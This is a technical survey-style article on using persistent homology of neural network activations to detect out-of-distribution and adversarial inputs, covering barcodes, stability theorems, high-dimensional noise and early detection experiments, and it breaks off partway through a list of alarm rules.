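# Topological data analysis of neural network representations as an anomaly signal

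## Persistent homology and how it is applied to a neural network

Topological data analysis describes the shape of a data set, including how many clusters the points form and whether they surround a loop or a cavity. Its main tool, persistent homology, connects points at increasing distances and records the scales at which these features appear and disappear. The method can be applied to a neural network because the network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in space. If unfamiliar inputs, attacks or training faults change the shape these points form, measuring that shape could reveal them.

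Herbert Edelsbrunner and colleagues introduced persistent homology in 2000, and Afra Zomorodian and Gunnar Carlsson gave it a general algebraic form a few years later. (Sergey Barannikov had described equivalent invariants in 1994, in work on Morse theory.) In 2014 Bianchini and Scarselli proved bounds on the number of holes in the region of inputs that a neural network assigns to one class, and the first uses of persistent homology on trained networks date from 2017. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) sorts the work into four groups, the largest of which studies internal representations and activations. *Exploring the Potential of Topological Data Analysis for Explainable Large Language Models* (Sekuloski, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2026) selected 26 studies from 451 records on language models and related networks. The surveys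 are much less useful for learning which methods work than for learning what people have tried. The 2026 review maps methods without comparing their performance, and an earlier one, *A Survey of Topological Machine Learning Methods* (Hensel, Moor and Rieck, 2021), does not compare methods at all because the experimental set-ups differ too much.

### Activations, odd inputs and the trouble with confidence

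A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Written for a whole layer $l$ at once,

$$a^{(l)} = \varphi\left(W^{(l)}a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right),$$

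where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ the biases and $\varphi$ is the fixed function. A layer of 512 units therefore gives 512 numbers per input, or one point in a space of 512 dimensions.

The last layer of a classifier has one output per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest output. Softmax turns the outputs $z_i$ into positive numbers that sum to one, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and people usually read the largest $p_i$ as the model's confidence.

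Out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples are the main concerns. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a network trained only on handwritten digits. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model err, often by too little for a person to notice. Ballester and colleagues add a third kind, the shifted example, which is a normal sample that has moved away from the real data, for instance through noise or blur.

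Low confidence is an unreliable alarm for all of these because of how softmax calculates it. Softmax divides all the probability among the classes the network has learned, leaving nothing for "none of these", and it depends only on the differences between outputs. For example, outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 67%. In a network without bias terms, whose units only set negative numbers to zero, multiplying the input by five multiplies every output by five. The outputs become 10, 5 and 0, and the confidence rises to 99.3%, even though the input is no more typical of the winning class. The problem is worse with adversarial examples, because an attacker can search for alterations that give the wrong class a high probability.

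Sekuloski and colleagues argue that confidence thresholds catch surface problems and can miss deeper changes in a model's internal geometry. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens. Confidence is still useful because many strange inputs get lower confidence than normal ones. It also takes no extra computation, so it is the baseline that any topological score has to beat.

### From points to a barcode

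Persistent homology needs a finite set of points and a distance between any two of them. It builds shapes out of simplices, which are points, edges, filled triangles, solid tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues. A simplex on $k+1$ points has dimension $k$. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that contains every face of each of its members, so a complex that contains a triangle also contains its three edges.

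The usual construction is the Vietoris–Rips complex, which includes as a simplex every set of points whose pairwise distances are all at most a threshold $t$. As $t$ grows from zero, the complex gains simplices and never loses any. This growing sequence of complexes is the Vietoris–Rips filtration.

Homology then counts holes by algebra. In the simplest version one works with sums of simplices in which two copies of the same simplex cancel. The boundary of an edge is its two end points, and the boundary of a triangle is its three edges. Go round any closed path of edges and each corner turns up twice, so the boundary of the whole path is zero. Such a path is a cycle. It surrounds a hole only if it is not itself the boundary of some collection of triangles in the complex. Three edges with no triangle between them make one hole; add the triangle and the hole is gone. In symbols,

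$$H_k = \ker \partial_k \,/\, \operatorname{im} \partial_{k+1},$$

where $\partial_k$ sends each $k$-dimensional simplex to its boundary. The dimension of $H_k$, the $k$-th Betti number, counts connected components for $k=0$, loops for $k=1$ and cavities for $k=2$.

Persistent homology tracks topological features as the scale changes. A feature's birth is the scale at which it first appears, and its death is the scale at which it merges into an older feature or fills in. Its lifetime is the difference between the two. The barcode lists the interval from birth to death for every feature. The persistence diagram shows the same information by plotting each interval as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other. H0 and H1 are the usual labels for features of dimension 0 and 1.

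The four corners of a unit square are enough to see all of this happen.

| Scale $t$ | What enters | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the four corners | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | the four sides | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 | both diagonals, four triangles, one tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

At scale 0 there are four H0 bars, one for each corner of the square. At scale 1 all four sides appear. Three of them are enough to connect the corners, so three H0 bars end at 1, while the fourth never ends because one connected component always remains. The last side closes a loop, which lasts until the diagonals appear at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. A diagonal splits the square into two triangles, and when their boundaries are added, the diagonal cancels and leaves the four sides. The loop is now the boundary of the two triangles combined, so it ends, after a lifetime of 0.414.

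Doubling the sides of the square doubles every bar, although the shape is the same. The H0 bars now end at 2, and the loop lasts from 2 to 2.828. Similarly, if a layer's activations get larger on attacked inputs, the bars get longer, and a researcher could report a change in topology when only the size has changed. The ratio of death to birth avoids this problem because scaling doesn't affect it, and it is 1.414 for both loops.

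Stretching a set of points also changes its barcode, even though topology in the strict sense ignores stretching. The four corners of a rectangle with sides 3 and 1 have finite H0 bars of length 1, 1 and 3, and a loop that lasts only from 3 to 3.162. A barcode therefore mixes topology with ordinary geometry, and in practice it often contains much more geometry than topology.

Loops may still be worth measuring. *The topology of representational geometry*, a paper on comparing neural representations, gives the example of a Gaussian cluster and the same cluster with a small hole in its centre. The two have similar covariance matrices, so a method that uses only covariance will hardly separate them, while H1 can. Whether trained networks produce such holes, and whether attacks open or close them, has to be tested empirically.

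### The H0 barcode and the minimum spanning tree

The barcode for connected components can be described much more simply, by going through all pairs of points from closest to farthest. If a pair links two separate components, they merge, and one H0 bar ends at that distance. If the two points already belong to the same component, H0 does not change.

This is also Joseph Kruskal's 1956 method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the points without loops at the least total length. Kruskal's algorithm accepts an edge if its ends lie in different components and discards it otherwise. Each accepted edge ends a bar, so the lengths of the finite H0 bars of $n$ points are exactly the $n-1$ edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives a short formal proof of this. *TopoSteer* (2026), a paper on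 steering language models, points out that ties can change the tree without changing the list of its edge lengths. In the square, for example, any three of the four equal sides form a minimum spanning tree, and all four possible trees have edge lengths 1, 1 and 1.

The same numbers turn up in statistics under another name. *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes that they are the merge heights of single-linkage clustering, the method that repeatedly joins the two clusters with the closest pair of points. An analyst who has never heard of homology can thus get a complete H0 barcode out of a standard clustering routine. (Papers differ on one convention. Some index the filtration by the radius of balls around the points instead of the distance between them, which halves every H0 value, so the square's bars would end at 0.5.)

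H0 therefore misses much of a point cloud's shape. Four points on a straight line, one unit apart, have the finite H0 bars 1, 1 and 1, just like the square, and the two differ only in H1. If a single outlier joins a cloud and is farther from every point than the longest edge of the existing tree, the tree keeps all its old edges and gains one, from the outlier to its nearest neighbour. The only change in the H0 barcode is a new bar whose length is the distance between those two points.

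H0 also takes far less computation. It needs only the pairwise distances, of which 1,000 points have 499,500. H1 needs triangles, and the same points have about 166 million. In the worst case, the standard algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of simplices (Georgiou, Kotsiantis and Sereti, 2026, *Topological Data Analysis*), although it usually runs much faster. (Sekuloski and colleagues give the worst case as the cube of the number of points, which is too low once triangles are included.) The amount of computation probably partly explains why nearly all the applications in the Sekuloski review use H0 and H1 rather than cavities or higher-dimensional features.

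### Comparing two barcodes

An alarm needs a way to say how far one barcode is from another. The standard distances work by matching. Pair each point of one diagram with a point of the other, or else with the nearest point on the diagonal, where birth equals death. The diagonal stands for features with no lifetime, and without it one couldn't compare diagrams of different sizes. The cost of a pair is the difference in birth or the difference in death, whichever is larger. The bottleneck distance takes the matching whose worst pair is as cheap as possible, and the $q$-Wasserstein distance adds up the costs of all pairs:

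$$W_\infty(D_1,D_2)=\inf_{\eta}\,\sup_{x}\,\|x-\eta(x)\|_\infty, \qquad W_q(D_1,D_2)=\inf_{\eta}\Big(\sum_{x}\|x-\eta(x)\|_\infty^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Here $\eta$ runs over all the possible matchings.

In H0, the unit square has three bars ending at 1 and the doubled square has three ending at 2. Each matched pair differs by 1, so the bottleneck distance is 1 and the 1-Wasserstein distance is 3. In H1, pairing the two loops would contribute 1.414, the difference between their deaths. Matching each loop to the diagonal contributes only half its lifetime, 0.207 and 0.414. The optimal matching therefore leaves the loops unpaired, giving a bottleneck distance of 0.414 and a 1-Wasserstein distance of 0.621. Short-lived features contribute little however far apart they are, which is intended if short bars are noise but loses information if they aren't.

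The bottleneck distance clearly reflects one large new gap between clusters, but it barely changes when several hundred bars lengthen slightly. The 1-Wasserstein distance adds up those small changes. Both distances are attractive for monitoring because stability theorems limit how far a small disturbance of the data can move a diagram. Topological uncertainty, the best-known score for single inputs, is a distance of this general kind between the diagrams of one input and the average training diagrams of its predicted class.

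Often researchers skip the matching and boil the barcode down to a number. The sum of the finite lifetimes is the total persistence (for H0, the length of the minimum spanning tree), and dividing by the number of bars gives the mean lifetime. The square has a mean H0 lifetime of 1, and the doubled square 2. Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total spreads over the bars. With lifetimes $\ell_i$,

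$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j}.$$

For the square's three finite bars, each $p_i$ is one third, so $E = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. Doubling the square's sides doesn't change the entropy, because dividing by the total length removes the scale. The rectangle with sides 3 and 1 has bars of unequal length and an entropy of 0.95.

The entropy still depends on the number of features after this normalisation, although Sekuloski and colleagues write that it does not. A barcode of $n$ equal bars has entropy $\log n$, so 100 equal bars give 4.61 and 200 give 5.30. A long prompt has more tokens than a short one and will tend to have a higher entropy for that reason alone. Mean lifetime falls as the number of points grows, because more points from the same source lie closer together and the tree's edges shrink. A fair comparison needs clouds of equal size or a correction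 such as dividing the entropy by $\log n$.

Other summaries keep more of the barcode. A Betti curve plots the number of features present at each scale, though different barcodes can have the same curve. A persistence landscape turns a barcode into a sequence of piecewise linear functions without losing information. One can average landscapes and feed them to an ordinary classifier.

### What researchers measure in a network

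None of this fixes what the points are, and the answer varies between studies more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

Some methods start from a single input and build its activation graph. The nodes are the network's units, and each edge is weighted by the size of the signal the input sends along it, $|W_{ji}\,a_i|$ for the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$. For example, suppose a toy network has two input units and two hidden units. The first input unit has weights 2 and 0.5 to the hidden units, and the second has weights −1 and 3. The input (1, 0.5) produces signals of size 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The filtration usually adds the heaviest edges first, so components merge at 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and the last edge closes a loop. The input (1, 2) produces signals of size 2, 0.5, 2 and 6, so components merge at 6, 2 and 2. Because the barcode depends on the input even when the model's weights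 are fixed, the activation graph is a candidate for a per-input score.

By the same argument as before, the H0 barcode here consists of the edge weights of the spanning tree with the greatest total weight. Loops are of little use on a graph between two neighbouring layers, because the graph contains no triangles and so its loops never fill in. Ballester and colleagues describe filtrations in which all nodes are present from the start, others in which a node enters with its first edge, and others in which nodes have their own weights. These choices give different births, and hence different diagrams, for the same network and input.

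A second approach analyzes the activations of one layer across a batch of inputs. Two hundred images yield two hundred activation vectors, and one can use the Vietoris–Rips filtration to find clusters and any loops in this point cloud. A single new image yields only one point, which has no shape of its own, so scoring it requires relating it to a reference cloud, for example by adding the point and seeing how the barcode changes.

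Language models avoid this problem because they split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for every token at every layer, so a single prompt gives a cloud of points. They also compute attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much each token draws on each of the others. Each attention head in each layer gives a graph, with the tokens as nodes and, for example, one minus the attention weight as the distance between them. The weights are not symmetric, so the construction needs a rule for combining the two directions. A model can have hundreds of heads, and Sekuloski and colleagues found that some studies analyse them separately while others merge them into one summary, often without specifying how.

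Finally, one can measure a model as a whole. Neural persistence, proposed by Rieck and colleagues, applies persistent homology to the weight matrix of each layer and needs no input. Another option is to run a fixed set of inputs through successive snapshots of a model. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters during fine-tuning.

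Point clouds also require a choice of distance. The vectors inside language models tend to spread much farther in a few directions than in others, so Euclidean distance mostly measures those few directions. Many studies use cosine distance, which compares only the angles between vectors. This removes the doubling problem, because doubling every activation leaves the angles unchanged, but it also discards any real information in the vectors' lengths. Other studies first rescale each direction by its variance. Georgiou and colleagues list sensitivity to choices like these among the recurrent failures of topological methods, so a result obtained with one distance and one layer may not hold for another distance or layer.

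### Mapper and zigzag persistence

Two other tools from topological data analysis appear often in this literature. Mapper, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2007, draws a data set as a graph. It uses a chosen function to assign each point a value, cuts the range of values into overlapping intervals, and clusters the points within each interval. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their clusters share points. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* contains typical examples. Some are graphs of the weight vectors in the image classifier VGG16, where the early layers form a circle of edge detectors. Another is a graph of features extracted from the small language model GPT-2, in which neighbouring nodes respond to related phrases.

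Zigzag persistence extends the barcode to sequences in which simplices can be removed as well as added. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues use it to track features across the layers of a language model, where two points may be neighbours in one layer but not in the next.

Researchers have mostly used both for exploration. Mapper produces a picture that depends on the chosen function, the overlap and the clustering method, and a person has to inspect it. Either method could become a detector with a rule for raising an alarm, but few people have added one, and almost all the scores researchers have tested for detection come from ordinary persistent homology.

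### Alarms about an input, a batch or a model

An alarm can concern one input ("do not trust this answer"), a batch ("this week's traffic differs from last month's") or a model ("this network may contain a backdoor"). Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another, and much of the confusion about topological monitoring comes from failing to distinguish them.

Significance is easiest to test for batches of inputs. A permutation test starts with a statistic that compares two sets of inputs, such as the Wasserstein distance between their persistence diagrams. It computes this statistic for the real division into normal and suspect inputs, then recomputes it many times with the labels shuffled. If 999 shuffles all give a smaller value than the real division, the p-value is 1/1000. Sekuloski and colleagues recommend this test and note that the studies they reviewed rarely report any formal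 test.

A batch test can show with high confidence that two sets differ, even when it reveals almost nothing about any one member. Suppose a score follows a bell curve on normal inputs, and the same curve shifted up by a fifth of a standard deviation on attacked ones. With 1,000 inputs of each type, the difference in means is about 4.5 standard errors, and the p-value is below one in 100,000. Yet if one attacked and one normal input are drawn at random, the attacked input has the higher score only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

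That 56% is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the usual measure for per-input scores. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank normal inputs above anomalies, so reversing its sign would help. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, which makes methods easy to compare. But a working monitor needs a threshold, and two scores with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at the one it uses.

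Papers therefore often report a second number, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95). This is the share of the negative class that the detector wrongly labels positive when its threshold is set to correctly recognise 95% of the positive class. Lower is better. Papers differ on which class is positive. Much of the work on out-of-distribution detection treats normal inputs as positive, so the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, and the FPR95 is the share of anomalies it also accepts. Other work treats anomalies as positive, so the detector flags 95% of anomalies, and the FPR95 is the share of normal inputs it also flags.

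The AUROC is the same whether normal inputs or anomalies are treated as the positives, provided the score's direction is reversed along with the labels, but the FPR95 can differ. For example, if 90 of 100 anomalies score above all 100 normal inputs and the other 10 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.90. With normal inputs as the positives, the FPR95 is 10%, because only the ten low-scoring anomalies are accepted as normal. With anomalies as the positives, the FPR95 is 100%, because catching 95 of them requires a threshold below every normal input.

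## What the theorems guarantee and where they stop

A barcode is useful for monitoring only if tiny changes in the data cannot change it drastically. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved that they cannot. Their theorem concerns a function $f$ on a space, such as altitude on a landscape, and the filtration formed by the regions where $f$ is at most $t$. If $f$ and $g$ are two functions on the same space, with diagrams $D(f)$ and $D(g)$, then

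$$d_B\big(D(f),D(g)\big)\le \max_x |f(x)-g(x)|,$$

where $d_B$ is the bottleneck distance. The conditions are mild. The space must be equivalent to a finite simplicial complex, the functions must be continuous, and the homology of the growing region must stay finite-dimensional and change at only finitely many values of $t$.

A version for finite simplicial complexes is more useful here because a network yields finitely many numbers. The function gives each simplex the scale at which it enters, and the right-hand side is the largest change in any entry scale. *Notes on an Elementary Proof for the Stability of Persistence Diagrams* (2021) builds on the fact that the algorithm assigns each feature the same starting and ending simplices as long as the simplices enter in the same order. If the entry scales change gradually, births and deaths therefore move no faster than the scales do. When two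 simplices swap places, their scales are equal at that moment, so the diagram doesn't jump.

The theorem also shows how a feature's lifetime limits what can remove it. The feature's point in the diagram has to reach the diagonal, which is half a lifetime away, so at least one entry scale must change by at least that much. The loop in the unit square has a lifetime of 0.414. Lengthening all four sides by 0.207 and shortening both diagonals by the same amount removes the loop, because all six distances become 1.207. The loop survives if every distance changes by less than 0.207.

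### Point clouds and outliers

For the Vietoris–Rips filtration of a point cloud, Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, give the bound

$$d_B\big(D(X),D(Y)\big)\le 2\,d_{GH}(X,Y).$$

The Gromov–Hausdorff distance $d_{GH}$ compares two clouds $X$ and $Y$ by their pairwise distances. A pairing matches every point of $X$ with at least one point of $Y$ and vice versa, and its mismatch is the largest difference between a distance in one cloud and the corresponding distance in the other. The smallest mismatch any pairing can achieve is $2d_{GH}$. If no point moves by more than $\varepsilon$, each pairwise distance changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, and so does the diagram. This bound is tight, because if two points one unit apart each move 0.05 outwards, their single finite bar grows from 1 to 1.1.

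Some numerical summaries are more stable than others. Under the same movement, the mean H0 lifetime changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, but the total H0 persistence of 1,000 points can change by up to 999 times that amount.

A change counts as "small" here only if no point moves far, so one distant outlier makes the change large. If a cloud of 1,000 points has no spanning-tree edge longer than 1, adding an outlier 10 units from its nearest neighbour moves the diagram by 5, half the length of the new bar, even though the original points have not moved. This sensitivity is desirable when a detector adds one suspect input to a clean reference cloud, but when it compares two batches, one corrupted record can produce the whole difference.

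### The bound for activation graphs

Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, applied the stability theorem to activation graphs. Let $x$ and $y$ be the lists of numbers that a layer receives for two different inputs, and let $D_\ell$ be the H0 diagram of that layer's activation graph. Then

$$d_B\big(D_\ell(x),D_\ell(y)\big)\le A_\ell\,\max_i|x_i-y_i|,\qquad A_\ell=\max_j\sum_i|W_{ji}|.$$

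Row $j$ of the weight matrix holds the incoming weights of unit $j$, so $A_\ell$ is the largest absolute row sum. Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this one-layer form to prove a similar result for predictive topological uncertainty, a variant for networks with random weights.

The toy network from the previous section has rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 3), whose absolute values sum to 3 and 3.5, so $A=3.5$. Its inputs (1, 0.5) and (1, 2) differ by at most 1.5 in any coordinate, so the bound is 3.5 × 1.5 = 5.25. The components merged at 2, 1.5 and 0.5 for one input and at 6, 2 and 2 for the other, so the actual bottleneck distance is 4.

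A tighter bound holds because each edge carries the signal of a single unit, so its weight changes by at most $|W_{ji}|$ times the change in that unit. The largest $|W_{ji}|$ is 3, which gives a bound of 4.5. The row sum is needed only to bound changes in the next layer's units, since each one adds up all its incoming signals and all of them may have changed.

If the network's activation function never enlarges differences (ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never does), a layer's outputs differ by at most $A_\ell$ times the difference between its inputs, so these constants multiply across layers. For example, suppose every $A_\ell$ is 10, as when each unit has 500 incoming weights with an average absolute size of 0.02. Suppose also that the largest single weight is 0.1 and that no pixel changes by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

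| Layer | Product of the constants | Bound on the diagram's shift | Tighter bound, using the largest weight for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

If activations stay between 0 and 1, no edge in this network can weigh more than 0.1, and no two diagrams can be farther apart than that. The simple bound is therefore uninformative from the first layer onward, and the tighter one from the third. Real changes are usually much smaller than the worst case, which requires the signs of the changes to line up with the signs of the weights at every layer. Random noise mostly cancels out, but an adversary searches for changes that don't cancel.

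The distance in topological uncertainty is the root mean square of the differences between corresponding bars. This can't exceed the largest difference, so the same bound applies. The score is less stable because its reference diagrams depend on the predicted class. At the boundary between two classes, an arbitrarily small change to the input can change the predicted class and therefore the reference diagrams, so the score can jump. The theorem does not limit that jump, and a successful adversarial example crosses such a boundary by definition.

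### Why stability is not detection power

Lacombe and colleagues remark that a low constant is "not crucial" for them, because they want their score to separate inputs. Stability alone does not ensure separation, since a score that equals zero for every input is perfectly stable but has an AUROC of 0.5.

Detection would need a bound in the other direction, under which anomalies move the diagram by at least some amount and normal inputs move it by less. No such bound can hold for all inputs. In the toy network, each of the four signals has the same size for the input (1, 0.5) as for (1, −0.5), so the two inputs give identical activation graphs and diagrams. But the hidden units receive totals of 1.5 and 2 from the first input and 2.5 and −1 from the second, so the network treats the two quite differently. This coincidence can't happen where activations are never negative, but others can, because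 the diagram keeps only a sorted list of edge weights and discards which units the edges connect.

According to the isometry theorem, a main subject of *The structure and stability of persistence modules* (2012), the bottleneck distance between two diagrams equals the interleaving distance between the families of homology groups behind them, which is roughly the shift in scale needed to map each family into the other consistently. The diagram therefore keeps everything that persistent homology records, but it can't recover what homology ignores. A small distance between diagrams thus doesn't guarantee that the underlying data are similar.

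Stability makes small attacks harder to detect. In the first layer, where the tighter bound is still informative, a slightly altered image must have almost the same diagram as the original, so any topological trace of the attack has to come from deeper layers or from the change of reference class.

### How many points are enough

Studies of activation clouds nearly always use a sample, so the diagram of the sample has to resemble that of the whole population. Chazal, Glisse and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis*, proved that for $n$ sampled points the expected error is at most

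$$C\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{1/b}.$$

The points must be independent draws from one distribution whose support (the smallest closed set with probability one) is compact. Every ball of radius $r$ around a point of the support must also have probability at least the smaller of $ar^b$ and 1. This rules out regions so thinly populated that a sample would miss them. The exponent $b$ acts as the dimension of the data, and the constant $C$ depends only on $a$ and $b$. Apart from the logarithmic factor, no estimator can guarantee a better rate.

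The factor multiplying $C$ depends strongly on the dimension $b$. With 1,000 points, it is 0.083 for $b=2$ and 0.61 for $b=10$. Halving it requires increasing the sample to about 4,900 points for $b=2$ and 2.2 million for $b=10$.

Activation vectors don't always meet the theorem's assumption of independence. They are independent when they come from images drawn at random from a data set, but not when they come from the tokens of one prompt, because a language model computes each token's vector from other tokens as well. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the point cloud of a single prompt, however long the prompt is.

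The limiting diagram depends on the support but not on how densely the points fill it, so an attack that makes a rare type of activation common, without creating a new type, leaves the limit unchanged. If the support is connected, its H0 diagram has no finite bars, so every finite H0 bar in the sample shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The mean H0 lifetime is then entirely an effect of finite sampling. It can still differ between normal and attacked inputs because it depends on density, but the convergence theorem gives no reason to trust that difference.

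Noise that moves points off the support greatly slows convergence. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) gives an upper bound of order $(\log n)^{-1/2}$ for Gaussian noise. Ignoring constants, increasing the sample from 1,000 points to a million lowers this bound only from 0.38 to 0.27.

### What high dimension does to a loop

Noise is also a problem because layers have so many units. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, start from two points at distance $\delta$ and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of their $d$ coordinates. The expected squared distance becomes

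$$\delta^2+2\sigma^2 d.$$

Without noise, the loop in a densely sampled circle of radius 1 appears near scale 0 and lasts until equilateral triangles with corners on the circle enter, at $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. If the circle lies in 512 dimensions and each coordinate has noise of standard deviation 0.1, the noise adds an average of $2\times0.01\times512=10.24$ to every squared distance. Neighbouring points are then about $\sqrt{10.24}=3.2$ apart, and the triangles enter at about $\sqrt{3+10.24}\approx3.64$.

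| Dimensions | Added to squared distances | Birth | Death | Lifetime | Death divided by birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any, without noise | 0 | near 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | very large |
| 50 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 512 | 10.24 | 3.20 | 3.64 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| 4,096 | 81.92 | 9.05 | 9.22 | 0.16 | 1.02 |

These values use average distances. Individual distances fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.1, regardless of the number of dimensions, and these fluctuations create spurious loops. In 4,096 dimensions, the true loop's lifetime is less than twice that standard deviation, so the loop is unlikely to stand out from the spurious ones.

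This large change in the diagram doesn't contradict the stability theorem. Noise of 0.1 per coordinate over 512 coordinates moves a typical point by $0.1\sqrt{512}\approx2.26$, which is more than the diameter of the circle, and the theorem allows the diagram to change a lot when points move that far.

Damrich and colleagues tested this with 1,000 points on a circle. They scored each diagram by the gap between the longest-lived and second-longest-lived loops, divided by the longest, and set the score to zero if no loop had a death-to-birth ratio of at least 1.25. With Euclidean distance in 50 dimensions, the score fell to zero at noise of about 0.2. At noise of 0.25, no persistent loop appeared beyond about 30 dimensions, where the formula above gives a ratio of 1.34. The ratio in the 512-dimensional example is only 1.14, so its loop would very probably be lost too.

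The method also fails differently depending on dimension. In the plane, noise pushes some points into the middle of the circle, so the hole fills in early. In 50 dimensions, the middle stays empty, but the distances between points become so similar that the loop forms late.

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, proved what happens in the limit, for noise that need not be Gaussian. They hold the number of points fixed, let the number of dimensions grow, and assume that the real structure occupies a fixed number of coordinates. With noise variance $\nu$ per coordinate, every pairwise distance approaches $\sqrt{2\nu d}$, give or take a bounded amount. The points move towards the corners of a regular simplex, a shape in which all the corners are equally far apart. All the finite H0 bars then have nearly the same length, $\sqrt{2\nu d}$, which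 depends on the noise and hardly at all on the data. Loops appear later and later but their lifetimes stay bounded, so relative to the scale they sink into the diagonal. (Hiraoka and colleagues index the filtration by ball radius, which halves these values.)

Cosine distance doesn't avoid this problem, because in the same setting the angle between any two points approaches 90 degrees. The Čech filtration does worse because it adds a triangle only when the balls around all three corners share a point. On a regular simplex, this creates loops from noise alone, and their lifetimes grow with $\sqrt d$.

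How far this applies to a trained network is less clear, because both theorems assume independent noise of equal size in every coordinate. Noise adds twice its total variance to the squared distance, and in activations a few directions often hold most of that variance. A layer of 512 units whose noise lies mainly in ten directions will behave more like a ten-dimensional space. Counting units therefore overstates the problem, so one has to measure the variance of the actual activations.

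### Remedies

Hiraoka and colleagues study normalised principal component analysis as a remedy, which keeps only the few directions in which the data vary most and rescales them to equal spread. They prove that the diagram then stays within a bounded distance of the true one as the dimension grows. But part of the proof shows that the compressed data and compressed pure noise have nearly the same diagram in the limit, so the method stops the error from growing but does not recover the shape.

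Damrich and colleagues found that performance fell when the number of components was above or below the true dimension of the data, which is rarely known in practice. The normalisation brought no consistent benefit.

They recommend changing the distance instead. Their method connects each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and discards the original distances, since nearest neighbours still carry information when all distances look alike. It then measures how easily a random walker gets from one point to another on this graph. Diffusion distance compares where walkers from the two points are likely to be after a set number of steps. Effective resistance is based on the average number of steps $H_{ij}$ from point $i$ to point $j$:

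$$\tilde d_{ij}=\frac{H_{ij}+H_{ji}}{\sum_k \deg(k)},$$

where $\deg(k)$ is the number of edges at point $k$. In a large graph this comes to depend almost entirely on the number of edges at the two end points, so Damrich and colleagues use a corrected version that subtracts those local terms. Both distances take all paths into account, so one stray edge across the circle does little harm. The same edge ruins shortest-path distance.

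They compared twelve alternatives to Euclidean distance on five synthetic shapes, reporting each method at its best settings. Diffusion distance and effective resistance did best on the circle, a pair of linked circles, a pinched circle and the sphere. On the torus, effective resistance only equalled Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did poorly, although denser sampling fixed this. On six sets of gene-activity data with known loops, the two distances again scored highest. In one set, from malaria parasites, both found the two expected cycles with scores above 0.9, while correlation distance alone did not.

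Both distances also fail eventually, but only at more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance. There is no proof that they are guaranteed to work. Damrich and colleagues suggest applying them to neural network activations but did not test this.

A further difficulty for anomaly detection is that the method protects loops from noise by discarding absolute distance, which may be the clearest sign that an input is unfamiliar. Every edge in this graph counts the same, whether it joins close neighbours or connects a distant outlier to its nearest points, and doubling all the activations leaves the graph unchanged.

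## Experiments that score one input at a time in small classifiers

Stability does not guarantee that anomalies get different scores from normal inputs, so this must be tested experimentally. The earliest experiments looked for adversarial examples. In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and built one activation graph of the whole network for each image. One layer has about 26 million connections, so they kept only the heaviest 1% of edges in each layer.

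### A graph of the whole network

In this construction each unit enters the filtration together with its heaviest edge, so components are born at different weights.

Suppose a layer has two input units with activations 2 and 1. The first connects to the two output units with weights 1 and 0.5, and the second with weights 0.2 and 3. Multiplying each activation by its weights gives the edges signals of 2, 1, 0.2 and 3. The edge with signal 3 starts one component, and the edge with signal 2 starts another. The edge with signal 1 joins them, which ends the younger component after a lifetime of 1. The older component survives the merge, so Gebhart and Schrater end it at the lowest signal, 0.2, after a lifetime of 2.8.

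Because a diagram does not record which units its edges connect, Gebhart and Schrater went back to the units and edges behind it. They kept the components whose lifetime exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ and called the result the persistent subgraph. Then they tried four rules for raising an alarm:

- Closest class. Count how often each unit turns up in the persistent subgraphs of training images of each digit, and find the digit whose usual units best match those of the new image. Raise an alarm if this is not the digit the network predicts.
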